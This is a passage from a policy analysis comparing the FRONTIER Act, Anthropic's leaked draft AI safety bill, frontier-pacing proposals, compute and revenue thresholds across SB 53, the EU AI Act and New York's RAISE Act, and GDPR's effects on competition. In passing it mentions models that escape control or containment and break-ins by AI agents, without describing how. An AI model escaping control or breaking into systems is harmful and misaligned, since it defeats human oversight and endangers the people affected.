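The verifier reports to the developer and the government at the same time, at least every six months. The developer has 14 days to describe how it will fix any problems, and the verifier then has another seven days to say whether it considers the fixes adequate. If the verifier concludes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. A verifier can lose its license if the models it approved turn out to be unsafe, unless it had found the fault and the developer ignored its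 advice.

The bill requires a license for the verifier instead of the developer, and a bad report does not by itself stop a release. But a shortage of verifiers could still hold up a company that grows into the top tier. It has 90 days to hire one, and it may struggle if only three exist and all are busy with OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The bill's drafters seem to have anticipated this, because the duty to hire a verifier begins only a year after the first one with spare capacity gets its license, and the Government Accountability Office must report every year on barriers to entry in the verification market.

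Verifiers also get broad immunity from lawsuits. Someone injured in a catastrophe could sue a verifier only for willful misconduct, proved by clear and convincing evidence. That may attract more firms to the work, but it means the main check on a careless verifier is the threat of losing its license. Developers get no such immunity, though they would under Dean Ball's certification scheme.

### Emergency orders

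The Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The underlying definition of catastrophic risk is close to SB 53's and has the same thresholds for deaths, injuries and damage.

The Secretary can first issue a provisional order based on a preliminary judgment. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary can skip this if there is no time. The developer then has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary has 30 days to hold it and decide. The Secretary must show adequate evidence for the order, although the Secretary can appoint the person who conducts the hearing. The order lapses after 45 days at most, and the Secretary can't issue a second one on the same facts.

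To continue the suspension, the Secretary has to issue a final order with written findings. The order lasts 90 days, and each renewal needs a new finding. The developer can go to court on ordinary grounds only after the final order is issued, and the judge can set it aside only if it is arbitrary or otherwise unlawful. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and willful violators could go to prison for up to 10 years.

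These orders can apply to frontier developers of any size. As with the licenses proposed in 2023, a startup with only one model would suffer most. If a suspension cost it $10 million a month, 45 days would cost it $15 million. But the startup would face this disadvantage only if the government thought its model might kill people.

An order would also cover fine-tuned copies of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs, so the developer couldn't avoid the order by retraining. It would be less effective against open weights, because it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act together with them. That probably excludes an unrelated person who downloaded the weights before the order was issued.

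### Thresholds that can only rise

The Under Secretary could raise the computing, revenue and spending thresholds but never lower them. The power to raise them protects smaller companies from the problem Ball described, in which a fixed threshold gradually comes to cover firms far behind the frontier. But if better algorithms let someone train a dangerous model with 5 × 10^25 operations, only Congress could bring that model under the law.

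The bill would also stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside auditing or incident reporting. It defines a developer as anyone who builds, trains or owns an AI model, so the ban covers developers well below the federal threshold. Small developers might then have no federal or state duties on these subjects.

In other respects the preemption clause is narrower than the one in the June draft, though it has no three-year limit. It spares general laws, rules on how people use AI, and laws that protect minors. California's AB 2013, on training data, would probably survive to the extent that it doesn't concern catastrophic risk. The sponsors' summary, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Section-by-Section Summary*, names SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the targets, which weakens any argument that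 the word "new" saves existing state laws.

The clause doesn't mention bans on dangerous releases, so it would apparently let California revive the ban in SB 1047, though the state couldn't require the safety reports that would help enforce it. State attorneys general could also choose to receive the federal reports and sue for the federal penalties.

### The draft Anthropic circulated

In a June essay, Amodei announced Anthropic's legislative proposal on testing frontier models. The company argued that it was time to "go beyond transparency to more serious and binding regulation of AI" (quoted in Quartz, 2026). Anthropic also wanted state rules to stay in force unless Congress passed something at least as rigorous as its proposal.

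The draft that *Politico* published on October 16 was supposed to turn those ideas into law. It would require safety frameworks, reports on new models, incident reports and whistleblower protections, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The table compares its more disputed terms with the FRONTIER Act.

| Question | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
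|---|---|---|
| Who may evaluate a developer? | At the top tier, verifiers with a federal license | Evaluators that register with the Commerce Department and vouch for themselves |
| Can officials write standards for evaluators and frameworks? | Yes | No |
| Who can block a model? | The Secretary of Commerce | A federal judge in Washington, if Commerce asks |
| How serious must the risk be? | Imminent, and more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or $1 billion in damage | The same numbers, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes control |
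| How much weight does Commerce's judgment get? | A good deal, since courts can overturn only unlawful orders | None, since the judge decides every question afresh |
| Can other federal officials act on the same danger? | No | No |
| Which state rules does it override? | Disclosure, auditing and incident reporting on catastrophic risk | The same, plus suspensions of a model because of catastrophic risk |

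Safety advocates complained that the draft's threshold for blocking a model was too high, but the FRONTIER Act uses the same numbers. As Bot Mutiny notes, none of the summer's reported break-ins by AI agents seems to have caused widespread deaths or $1 billion in damage. An official trying to block one of those models under either text would have had to show that it might do something much worse.

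A bigger difference is that the FRONTIER Act licenses evaluators and the draft does not. Hashim reports that Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research institute, warned that without licensing, auditors would compete to sell "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". The draft prohibits payments that depend on the result, but a lab can still hire a different auditor the next year. Developers also choose their verifiers under the FRONTIER Act, so verifiers still have a reason to be lenient, but those that are risk losing their license.

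Commerce's lack of rulemaking power makes this worse. If the first evaluators turned out to be useless, it couldn't set a minimum standard, and the states would already have lost their power to do so. Nat Purser of AVERI, which works on AI auditing, said that a law overriding state safety rules should at least create a federal system that "can evolve in time". That seems a modest request, since AI changes every few months.

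The draft was stronger than the FRONTIER Act in a few places. Hashim credits it with good rules on AI companies' security and with provisions on models that escape containment and AI that automates AI research. Its whistleblower protection is another improvement on the House bill.

### Judges or the Secretary of Commerce

The angriest reactions concerned the power to block a model. Under Anthropic's draft, Commerce would have to make its own detailed case to a judge, who would have to consider the harm a suspension would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft doesn't require the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model available. Listing only the harms of a suspension does push the judge against ordering one, though the judge would arguably have the other harm in mind already, because Commerce must first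 prove a risk of mass casualties or enormous damage.

Calvin also thought the draft would probably make it harder for a court to restrict a frontier model. California, for example, is seeking a court order restricting a model in its suit against OpenAI. Under Anthropic's draft, OpenAI could have argued that no state court may suspend a model because of catastrophic risk.

Anthropic had a reason to fear officials who can act alone. Over the summer, export controls had shut down two of its most advanced models after what *Politico*, quoted by Bot Mutiny, called "a whirlwind series of phone calls" between the administration and the company. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* reported that in June Anthropic was also fighting the Pentagon in court over being blacklisted as a supply chain risk, and was preparing to go public. A Secretary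 of Commerce who could suspend a model for 45 days could use that power to punish or threaten a company for its politics.

Anthony Cimino, the head of Anthropic's federal affairs team, defended the draft along these lines in a statement that Mowshowitz quotes. He said the power to halt a model "should be guarded against abuse" and compared the procedure to emergency court orders in workplace safety. But he accepted that the bar "can't be so high that the power never gets used".

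Mowshowitz thinks the company put its business interests first, but he doesn't deny that abuse is possible, and he calls the government's summer intervention terribly ad hoc. He still thinks officials must be able to stop a dangerous model first and argue afterward, because some mistakes with frontier AI can't be undone. He also points out that the workplace safety law lets a court issue a temporary order without notifying the employer.

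That last detail suggests a compromise in which a judge could grant a short suspension within hours on limited evidence, then hold a full hearing a week later. This would protect the company from an official with a grudge without making the public wait for a trial. Fear of abuse is a good argument for involving a judge early, but it doesn't justify letting evaluators vouch for themselves or taking away the states' power to suspend a model.

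The FRONTIER Act also tries to restrain the executive. Its emergency orders would be the only way for a federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk, and a developer could sue over any other attempt. An administration might get around this by giving a different reason, such as keeping a model away from foreign buyers. Anthropic's draft has a similar ban on other agencies, but Cimino said it would not replace export controls. The draft therefore might not have prevented what happened to the company in the summer either.

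Anthropic soon promised to change the text. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company told lawmakers its wording on state laws was "not precise enough". Cimino said the company wanted states to keep an important role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a lab's ability to shut down a model. If the new version does this, it will leave states more power over evaluators than the FRONTIER Act would. He also said it was probably time to revisit the risk thresholds, which came from California law. He promised only to keep talking about blocking models.

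### Slowing the frontier

Another reason for the draft's gaps, Cimino said, was that some of the company's ideas were too new to put into legal language. He meant those in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay the company's chief executive published in September. Amodei wrote that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" so that work on the risks could keep up. He said the company had previously been accused of hype and regulatory capture for requesting regulation.

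Two other leading labs, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, also put forward plans. OpenAI published its blueprint for a federal framework on June 2, one day after a White House executive order on advanced AI and in the same week that Sam Altman met congressional leaders (Khan, 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). By December, OpenAI also wanted to pace development, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

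That second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, appeared on November 30. It proposes principles for legislation, including mandatory risk assessments and outside evaluators who work inside a lab with much the same access as employees. Its most concrete proposal is that a company wait 60 to 90 days after training a new frontier model before using it in research on the next one. This is meant to prevent a loop in which each model quickly builds a better successor. Anthropic said it would start with an experimental wait of 14 days.

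In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) tested waiting periods in a forecasting model built by the AI Futures Project. In the forecast, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The effect is small because researchers keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei had written in his September essay of gaining a year or two.

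Safety researchers wanted much more. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) called the essay a step in the right direction but argued that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and so probably an agreement with China. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compared the proposed pacing to driving toward a cliff in fog and slowing from 90 kilometers an hour to 85.

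Anthropic's 14-day wait applies only to models that advance the frontier, so a company six months behind could use each of its new models immediately. If a leader lost 126 days and this follower lost none, the gap would shrink from about 180 days to 54. The wait concerns a lab's own research, so the leader could apparently still sell the model during that time. The wait would therefore cost the leader far less than the delays before release in the 2023 licensing proposals.

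### An exemption from antitrust law

A lab that slows down alone helps its rivals, so it would like the others to slow down too. But US antitrust law generally prohibits competitors from agreeing to hold back their products, even for a good reason. Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, have proposed an exemption for cooperation on safety.

Labs can cooperate on safety without harming customers, for example by telling each other about ways to break their safeguards, and fear of a lawsuit shouldn't stop them from doing so. But if the three largest labs agree on when to release their next models, they are behaving like a cartel, whatever their motives. The agreement could let them postpone an expensive race and keep selling their current models for longer.

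As with the cash subsidy in Stigler's oil example, newcomers would share the benefit, because outsiders would gain ground every month the labs waited. The labs would then have both safety and commercial reasons to ask the government to slow the outsiders down. Pacing could therefore lead to a demand for control over entry even if nobody intended it at first.

A waiting period written into law needs no antitrust exemption, because the companies wouldn't be agreeing to anything with each other. Where companies need to talk, Congress could protect exchanges of safety information but not discussions of prices or customers, and require that any developer be allowed to join. An exemption that allowed private agreements on release dates would deserve much more suspicion.

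### Too strict and too weak

The critics disagree about what is wrong with the companies' proposals. David Sacks dismissed the idea of government approval for models as a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that issue driving licenses. Cohere, a Canadian developer much smaller than OpenAI, asked "Who gets to define the rules for AI". Some people on the left reject any law a company has written.

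Sacks's comparison doesn't fit either bill very well. A new driver needs a license before driving alone, but both bills would let a developer release a model without waiting for approval. The comparison would be fairer if, over time, no company dared to release a model without a verifier's report.

Cohere's question is harder to dismiss because the FRONTIER Act requires developers to describe how they use "widely-accepted" industry practices, and the labs that have written frameworks for years created most of those practices. Officials will probably also learn what is possible from the same few companies. A public rulemaking at least gives Cohere a chance to object, which it wouldn't have had under a private draft with no rulemaking.

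The objection from the left also has some merit, since the public saw Anthropic's text only because someone leaked it. But interest groups often send Congress draft language, and Carpenter and Moss would still judge a bill by what it does for the public. Company drafting does affect the small choices in a bill, such as a clause directing judges to consider harm to the developer.

In August Amodei replied to the charge of entrenchment, arguing that his proposals would slow the frontier companies and favor smaller ones. The table compares the main provisions with both charges.

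| Provision | Does it entrench leading labs? | Does it dilute regulation? |
|---|---|---|
| Licensed verifiers (FRONTIER Act) | Somewhat, if a growing company can't find one | No |
| Emergency orders at any size (FRONTIER Act) | Somewhat, because a company with one model suffers most | No |
| Thresholds that only rise (FRONTIER Act) | No, they spare smaller rivals | Yes, if small models become dangerous |
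| Self-certified evaluators (Anthropic's draft) | Hardly, because cheap evaluations suit small companies too | Yes |
| No suspension without a judge (Anthropic's draft) | No | Yes, if judges are slow or demand too much proof |
| Override of state safety laws (both) | Hardly, since those laws already spare small companies | Yes, especially without federal rulemaking |
| Waiting period for the most advanced models (Amodei's essay) | No, unless followers must wait too | A 14-day version asks for very little |

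Amodei's reply holds up fairly well. The provisions that might hurt a challenger are mostly in the FRONTIER Act, and even that bill puts its heaviest duties on companies that have spent at least $10 billion. The evidence for dilution is much stronger, and most of it comes from Anthropic's draft.

The same features often produce both results. Evaluators that need no license cost startups little, but large labs can easily manipulate them. Denying a regulator the power to write rules prevents incumbents from persuading it to write rules in their favor, but also prevents it from fixing a bad law. Making Anthropic's draft stricter would require adding some of the licensing and official discretion that people like Sacks object to.

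Both charges could still be true of the draft, for the reason the former congressional staffer gave Wei and colleagues. Complying with much of the draft would have cost Anthropic little, while a rival with no safety framework would have had to catch up. But the rival's extra cost would probably have been small, because the draft let it choose an evaluator that required almost nothing.

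## Which developers the thresholds exempt

Amodei's claim that his proposals favor smaller companies depends on where a law sets its thresholds. A company below all of them is exempt, however dangerous its models are. SB 53, the EU AI Act and the FRONTIER Act all use training compute as their first criterion but differ in which others they add.

| | SB 53 | EU AI Act (systemic risk) | FRONTIER Act |
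|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^25 | More than 10^26 |
| Revenue, with affiliates | Full duties above $500 million in the last calendar year | No test | Over 36 months, more than $50 million for the middle tier and $5 billion for the top |
| AI development spending | No test | No test | Over 36 months, at least $1 billion for the middle tier and $10 billion for the top |
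| Can officials add a model below the compute threshold? | No | Yes, the Commission can designate it | No |
| Who can move the compute threshold? | The legislature | The Commission | The Under Secretary, but only upward |

### Six developers and three laws

Labs rarely publish how much compute they use. The research group Epoch AI estimates it from a model's size and training data or from the hardware. When it can't do either, it uses benchmark scores. On models whose compute Epoch AI already knew, the benchmark method was off by a factor of 2.2 on average. All the figures below are estimates, except those in the last row, which describes an invented company.

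| Developer | Largest training run with a public estimate | Annual revenue | AI development spending over 36 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1.5 × 10^26 (Claude Opus 4, 2025) | $4.5 billion in 2025, much more in 2026 | Almost certainly over $10 billion |
| xAI, now part of SpaceX | 5 × 10^26 (Grok 4, 2025) | $500 million on its own, billions with SpaceX | Probably over $10 billion |
| Mistral | 2.1 × 10^25 (Mistral Large 2, 2024) | $400 million | Unknown |
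| DeepSeek | 3 × 10^24 (V3, 2024) | Under $1 billion | Unknown |
| Alibaba | 8 × 10^24 (Qwen-2.5 72B, 2024) | $4.9 billion from AI, far more as a group | Probably over $1 billion |
| Lab without sales | 2 × 10^26 | $10 million | $2 billion |

Anthropic's revenue figure is a projection from late 2025. At that time, it was spending about $4.1 billion a year on training, according to Epoch AI's breakdown. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts the company's bill for computing and infrastructure at almost $10 billion for July to September 2026 alone, though part of that went to serving customers. The revenue figures for xAI and Mistral, from the research site AIMultiple, and for Alibaba, from China AI Map's *Revenue & ARR*, are less reliable. The DeepSeek compute figure is an estimate from the usual rule of thumb, based on the 37 billion parameters that V3 activates for each token and its 14.8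 trillion training tokens.

On those figures, the three laws would sort the companies like this.

| Developer | SB 53 | EU safety duties | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Full duties | Yes | Top tier |
| xAI | Full duties | Yes | Probably top tier |
| Mistral | Exempt | Yes | Exempt |
| DeepSeek | Exempt | No, unless designated | Exempt |
| Alibaba | Exempt | No, but close to the threshold | Exempt |
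| Lab without sales | Lighter duties | Only if it offers the model in the EU | Lowest tier |

The entries for Mistral, DeepSeek and Alibaba are based on models from 2024, and any of the three companies may have trained a larger one since. DeepSeek would have needed about 30 times V3's compute to reach the American threshold. If Alibaba has reached it, SB 53's full duties apply to it immediately, because the law counts the whole group's revenue, including its online shopping revenue.

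The same rule matters for xAI, which on its own was close to SB 53's revenue threshold. SB 53 defines an affiliate as any company under common control, according to the text on Counsel Stack, so revenue from Elon Musk's other businesses probably counted toward the threshold even before SpaceX bought xAI.

Mistral has heavier duties at home in the EU than in California. Clark (2024), in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, guessed that Mistral had already passed the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP and predicted that the EU would have to regulate far more companies than it expected. He was at least partly right, since Epoch AI's mid-2025 list has 33 models above that threshold, from 12 developers, including Huawei and the Saudi oil company Aramco.

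A company's size is not enough to bring it under any of these laws. Epoch AI estimated the training compute of Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, then still in training, at 5.2 × 10^25 operations, which is below SB 53's threshold. If Meta had never trained a larger model, it would have had no obligations under SB 53, despite being one of the richest companies in the world. Epoch AI counts Meta among the five labs with the most compute, so it has probably trained a larger model since.

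### Compute as a first filter

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler made the main case for compute in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They value compute because it is linked to capability, it is known before training, and outsiders can in principle verify it. But they want to use it only as a first filter. Crossing the threshold would lead to a notification or tests, and the test results would help decide which safeguards the model needs.

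Sara Hooker, who then led Cohere's research lab, argued against compute thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She thought the relationship between compute and risk was too uncertain, and changing too fast, for a fixed threshold to reduce risk. Commercial interest doesn't explain her objection well, because a high threshold would exempt a smaller developer like Cohere.

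Heim and Koessler also call compute an imperfect proxy. The two positions differ on whether an imperfect filter is better than none. Missing a dangerous model is a more serious error than covering a harmless one, because nobody then has to test the dangerous model, whereas the developer of a harmless model only has to do some unnecessary tests.

Scott Wiener defended SB 1047's threshold in 2024 as "a clear way to exclude" models that evidence had shown could not cause critical harm, SecurityWeek reported. That was sensible for the models of 2024, but the evidence doesn't apply to later models trained with the same compute. If training methods become twice as efficient every year, a capability that took 10^26 operations in 2024 will take 2.5 × 10^25 in 2026, which is above the EU's threshold and well below the American one.

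According to *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, an early version of SB 1047, from May 2024, also covered any model likely to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. Legislators later replaced that test with the $100 million cost threshold, which helped small developers but exempted efficient models.

The same paper notes that President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Newsom raised concerns about small, specialized models like these in his veto message. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act cover only general models trained on broad data, so they would exempt a model of any size trained only on biological data.

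### What training compute no longer shows

Since 2024, developers have found several ways to improve a model without a much larger training run. Caputo (2025) argues that compute thresholds were designed for a period when progress came mainly from larger pretraining runs (the initial training on huge amounts of text), and that this period seems to be ending. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites Grok 4, which was pretrained on more data than any earlier model, yet evaluators did not find it much better than smaller rivals such as GPT-5.

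Reinforcement learning is the easiest of these methods for the law to handle. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act both add its computing operations to those of the original training, so a model with 8 × 10^25 operations of pretraining and 3 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning passes the threshold.

A reasoning model does better when it has more time to work on an answer, but this inference computing happens after training, and none of the three laws counts it toward the threshold. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) give the example of OpenAI's o1-mini, a small reasoning model that could outperform many frontier models in coding and mathematics. They think SB 1047 would almost certainly not have covered o1-mini.

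Ball and Ramakrishnan also list questions that anyone writing a compute test has to answer. If a training run fails halfway and restarts, does the lost compute count? Does the compute used to generate synthetic training data count? If a covered model produces a more efficient design, does the threshold apply to the cheaper model built with it? Two states could use the same number but answer these questions differently, and so cover different models. Developers would also have a reason to choose whichever answer kept them below the threshold.

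*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) tries to limit such gaming. It would count compute used for discarded branches of a training run and for the "teacher" model in distillation, where a developer trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one. But it would exclude openly available resources, so a company that distilled another developer's open-weight model could ignore the teacher's compute. It would be unfair to count a training run against a startup that never paid for it, but the startup's model may still have gained many of the teacher's capabilities.

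### New York's distillation clause

As first written, New York's RAISE Act defined a frontier model in two ways, according to the text published by the New York State Senate. The first was a model trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost above $100 million. The second was any model made by distilling such a model, with no minimum compute. Distillation included training a smaller model on a larger one's output.

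The duties applied only to a "large developer", defined as a company that had trained at least one frontier model costing more than $5 million and had spent more than $100 million in total on computing for frontier models.

Suppose a leading lab spends $10 million distilling its best model into a small, cheap one. Because the lab is already a large developer, it would have had to write a safety protocol for the small model and keep records of its tests. Now suppose a rival spends $6 million training a copy on the best model's answers. The copy would also have been a frontier model, but the rival would have had no duties until its total spending on such models passed $100 million, which would have taken 17 of them.

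So the clause would have covered the small models of big labs, perhaps including some of OpenAI's mini models, but not cheap copies made by others. Even a big lab's model wouldn't have counted if it was a copy of a copy, because the definition required distillation from a model that had itself passed both the compute and cost tests. To enforce the clause against a rival, the state would also have had to prove whose outputs the rival had used.

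Legislators could have covered the $6 million copy by deleting the $100 million requirement. But that would have put the full duties on a company that could afford perhaps little more than a $6 million training run, the sort of company Andreessen Horowitz said it was defending.

### Revenue and spending

Revenue is a fair measure of whether a developer can pay for compliance, but it doesn't reliably indicate danger. The Decoder reports that Perplexity, which sells AI search, ElevenLabs, which sells synthetic voices, and Cognition have each passed $500 million in revenue. A law with only a revenue threshold would treat all three like frontier labs. SB 53 avoids this by applying a compute threshold first.

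A developer's revenue also depends on its accounting method. When a customer buys through a cloud platform, OpenAI books only its own share of the sale and Anthropic books the full price, according to Epoch AI. Suppose a developer sells $600 million of access this way and the platforms keep 20%. Its revenue would be $600 million under Anthropic's method and $480 million under OpenAI's, and SB 53's threshold lies between the two. The law uses the term "gross revenues", which suggests the larger figure, but its definitions don't specify which method applies.

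SB 53 also bases a company's duties on its sales in the previous calendar year. A company whose sales jump from $100 million to $2 billion in a year keeps its lighter duties until the following January. The FRONTIER Act reassesses companies on the first day of every month, based on the previous 36 months, so a fast-growing company would take on heavier duties sooner.

A spending threshold reflects the scale of a lab's research better than a revenue threshold does, and it can cover a lab that hasn't sold anything yet. The U.S. House of Representatives bill counts money spent on developing, training, modifying, securing and evaluating AI. This gives developers near the threshold a small perverse incentive to spend less on safety tests, since that spending brings them closer to it.

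A spending test would be hardest to apply to the biggest companies. Epoch AI's estimates of the compute available to Google DeepMind and Meta's AI lab have wide ranges because outsiders can't tell how the parent companies divide their chips among research, cloud customers and other products. A regulator could demand the accounts, but Google would still have a lot of freedom in deciding which costs to count as development. Google would be far above any likely threshold anyway, so this matters more for a mid-sized cloud company with a small AI lab.

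The FRONTIER Act's main weakness is the revenue test attached to its spending test. The invented lab in the table has spent twice the amount required for the middle tier, but it stays in the lowest tier because its sales are only $10 million a year, or about $30 million over 36 months. If the middle tier's duties cost $2 million a year, they would take 0.3% of the lab's development budget. The exemption spares a company that could easily pay, and whose unreleased models the public knows least about. Dropping the revenue test would close this gap without affecting any company that had spent less than $1 billion.

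### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan want the law to apply to companies instead of models. It would cover any company whose total annual spending on AI research or on compute passed a set amount. There would be no revenue test, so a lab without sales would be covered if it spent enough. They estimate that five to ten American firms produce frontier systems, at a cost of hundreds of millions or billions of dollars.

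The law could then cover everything such a company does, including its small distilled models and the models it never releases. It could also cover matters that have little to do with any one model, such as keeping new algorithms secret and watching for employees who might sabotage safety systems. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that American law already regulates insurers and financial firms this way, because their products change quickly. They leave open how strict the duties should be and think the main task for now is to help the government and the public understand the risks.

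SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act adopt only part of this idea. Both impose heavier duties on larger companies, but a company's framework has to cover only its models trained with more than 10^26 operations. OpenAI can therefore be fully regulated and still release a small reasoning model that the rules don't cover. An earlier version of SB 53 would have covered that model.

A rule for companies is good for competition because a startup can easily tell that it is exempt, without needing a lawyer to count its failed training runs. But the rule would cover a capable challenger that spends little last. Ball and Ramakrishnan can reasonably reply that frontier development is expensive, but Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) found that the best open-weight models trailed closed ones by only about four months in early 2026. If a developer can follow that closely on a much smaller budget, a high spending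 threshold will leave out models that match the frontier of a few months before.

### How many models will pass

As computing gets cheaper, more models cross any fixed threshold. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected 10 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2026, about 30 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Its projections for 2030 ranged from 61 in the low scenario to 528 in the high one, depending mainly on investment and how many developers could afford large training runs. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gave median forecasts of 81 models above 10^26 and 165 above 10^25 by the end of 2028.

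It isn't possible to tell from public data whether these forecasts are on track. Epoch AI's mid-2025 list includes only two models with estimates above 10^26 operations, Grok-3 and, less certainly, Claude Opus 4. In September 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, released in July 2025, as the largest known training run. Compute for frontier language models had been growing about fivefold a year, and at that rate someone would have trained a model with 2.5 × 10^27 operations by the middle of 2026. Perhaps the labs trained smaller models and used the rest of their compute for experiments, as Transformer suggests. Or they may have trained larger models without disclosing them. A regulator with access to the labs' records could find out, but a competitor or a journalist can't easily tell which models the law covers.

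A few labs could release most of the 200 models, so the number of regulated companies could be much smaller. In California, the revenue test would still limit the full duties to developers with large sales. The EU has no revenue test. At the computing price assumed earlier, a training run of 10^25 operations costs about €14 million. If that price halved twice, the run would cost €3.5 million, and the EU's safety duties would start to apply to quite ordinary companies unless the Commission raised the threshold.

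One alternative is a threshold that rises with the size of the largest training run. A threshold set at one-tenth of the year's largest run would cover only 11 notable models in 2030, according to Epoch AI's median projection. But a model doesn't become safer because someone else has trained a bigger one, and officials would have to know the size of the largest run.

### Developers abroad

As written, all three laws can apply to a foreign developer that releases open weights. The EU AI Act covers anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are based (Osborne Clarke, 2026). The FRONTIER Act applies to developers operating in "interstate or foreign commerce", which should include a Chinese company offering its model to Americans, and it treats releasing a model for others to copy as deployment. SB 53 refers to a "person who has trained" a frontier model, without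 specifying a location.

A law that covers a foreign developer may still be hard to enforce. Alibaba has customers and investors in the West, so it would have something to lose if it ignored a fine. A developer with no office or assets abroad could ignore one with little consequence, and it couldn't recall copies of its model that people had already downloaded. An American company that only hosts those copies hasn't trained the model, so it isn't a frontier developer under either American text.

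Going by public figures, DeepSeek and Alibaba are currently below SB 53's compute threshold, so they would be exempt even if they were based in San Francisco. That makes it harder to argue that the law protects American labs from them, since it gives those labs duties that their Chinese competitors don't have. It also means that if a DeepSeek or Alibaba model turned out to be dangerous, California would have had no right to a report on it.

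### The price of an exemption

Exempting startups that fine-tune someone else's model with a few euros' worth of compute is much easier to defend than exempting a lab with $2 billion to spend. The first exemption protects thousands of companies whose safety frameworks would add little, while the second spares almost nobody hardship. If Congress wanted to close one gap, ending the second exemption would harm competition least.

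Any rule based on size will have trouble with cheap, capable models, because it will either exempt their makers or also cover smaller companies for which compliance is a real expense. The EU's power to designate individual models avoids this by letting officials act on evidence about the model itself, but it also gives them discretion that an established lab might try to influence. Lawmakers could instead give small developers only the least expensive duties, such as reporting serious incidents, and require audits only of large ones. The maker of the $6 million copy would then have to report an accident, but not look for the danger beforehand.

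## What happened to competition after GDPR and other size-sensitive rules

California's SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, and the European Commission could not enforce the EU's duties for general-purpose models until August 2026, so it is too early to measure how these laws affect competition. The closest well-studied case is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an EU privacy law that took effect on May 25, 2018. It limits how companies collect, use and share personal data, and EU regulators expect websites to get their users' consent before tracking them. Fines can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher. The law applies to companies of any size, and the economist Jiménez Hernández estimates that it affected more than 20 million firms.

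Economists have since studied how GDPR affected suppliers, apps, investment and profits. They found some harm to small companies, but several of the best-known estimates are less reliable than they sound, or describe effects that were shorter-lived than they sound.

### Websites and their suppliers

Most websites rely on other companies for services such as advertising, visitor statistics and videos. A visitor's browser contacts these suppliers when the page opens, so researchers can count them without access to the website's internal records.

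For *Privacy & market concentration* (2022), Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg scanned more than 27,000 popular websites 14 times between May and December 2018, each time posing as a visitor from France. A week after GDPR took effect, the average site had cut its suppliers from 14.5 to 12.4, a drop of about 15%. Sites tended to keep the biggest suppliers. When a site that used both Google's advertising platform and a competitor dropped one of the two, it kept Google 98.9% of the time.

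Economists often measure concentration by adding up the squares of every firm's percentage market share. The result runs from almost zero, for a market with many tiny firms, to 10,000 for a monopoly. By this measure, concentration among the suppliers rose 17%, from 146 to 171 points. Without Google and Facebook, it would have fallen by 6%.

Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues (2022), in *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance*, followed more websites for longer and found an increase of only 1.7%.

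| | Johnson and colleagues | Peukert and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Websites | More than 27,000 | More than 110,000 |
| Period | May to December 2018 | May 2017 to November 2018 |
| Where the scans appeared to come from | France | California |
| Concentration before GDPR | 146 points | 951 points |
| Increase after GDPR | 25 points (17%) | 16 points (1.7%) |

The two results are fairly close in points. The percentages differ so much because the starting levels differ. That is apparently because Johnson and colleagues count Google's products as separate suppliers, while Peukert and colleagues add them together. Anyone who quotes the 17% should probably mention that the starting level was low.

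Google's share of all contacts between websites and suppliers rose modestly, by 0.3 percentage points from 29.7%. It gained 1.4 points in visitor statistics but lost 1.1 in video and audio players. The number of websites contacting its services fell by about 2.4%, so its share grew while the market shrank.

By the end of 2018, the average site again used as many suppliers as before GDPR, and overall concentration was only 0.6% above its old level. Advertising, the category regulators had criticized most, was still 6.3% more concentrated. *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness*, a 2023 review, cites the 17% increase as evidence that small firms are increasingly disadvantaged. That is hard to reconcile with the fact that most of the increase had disappeared within seven months.

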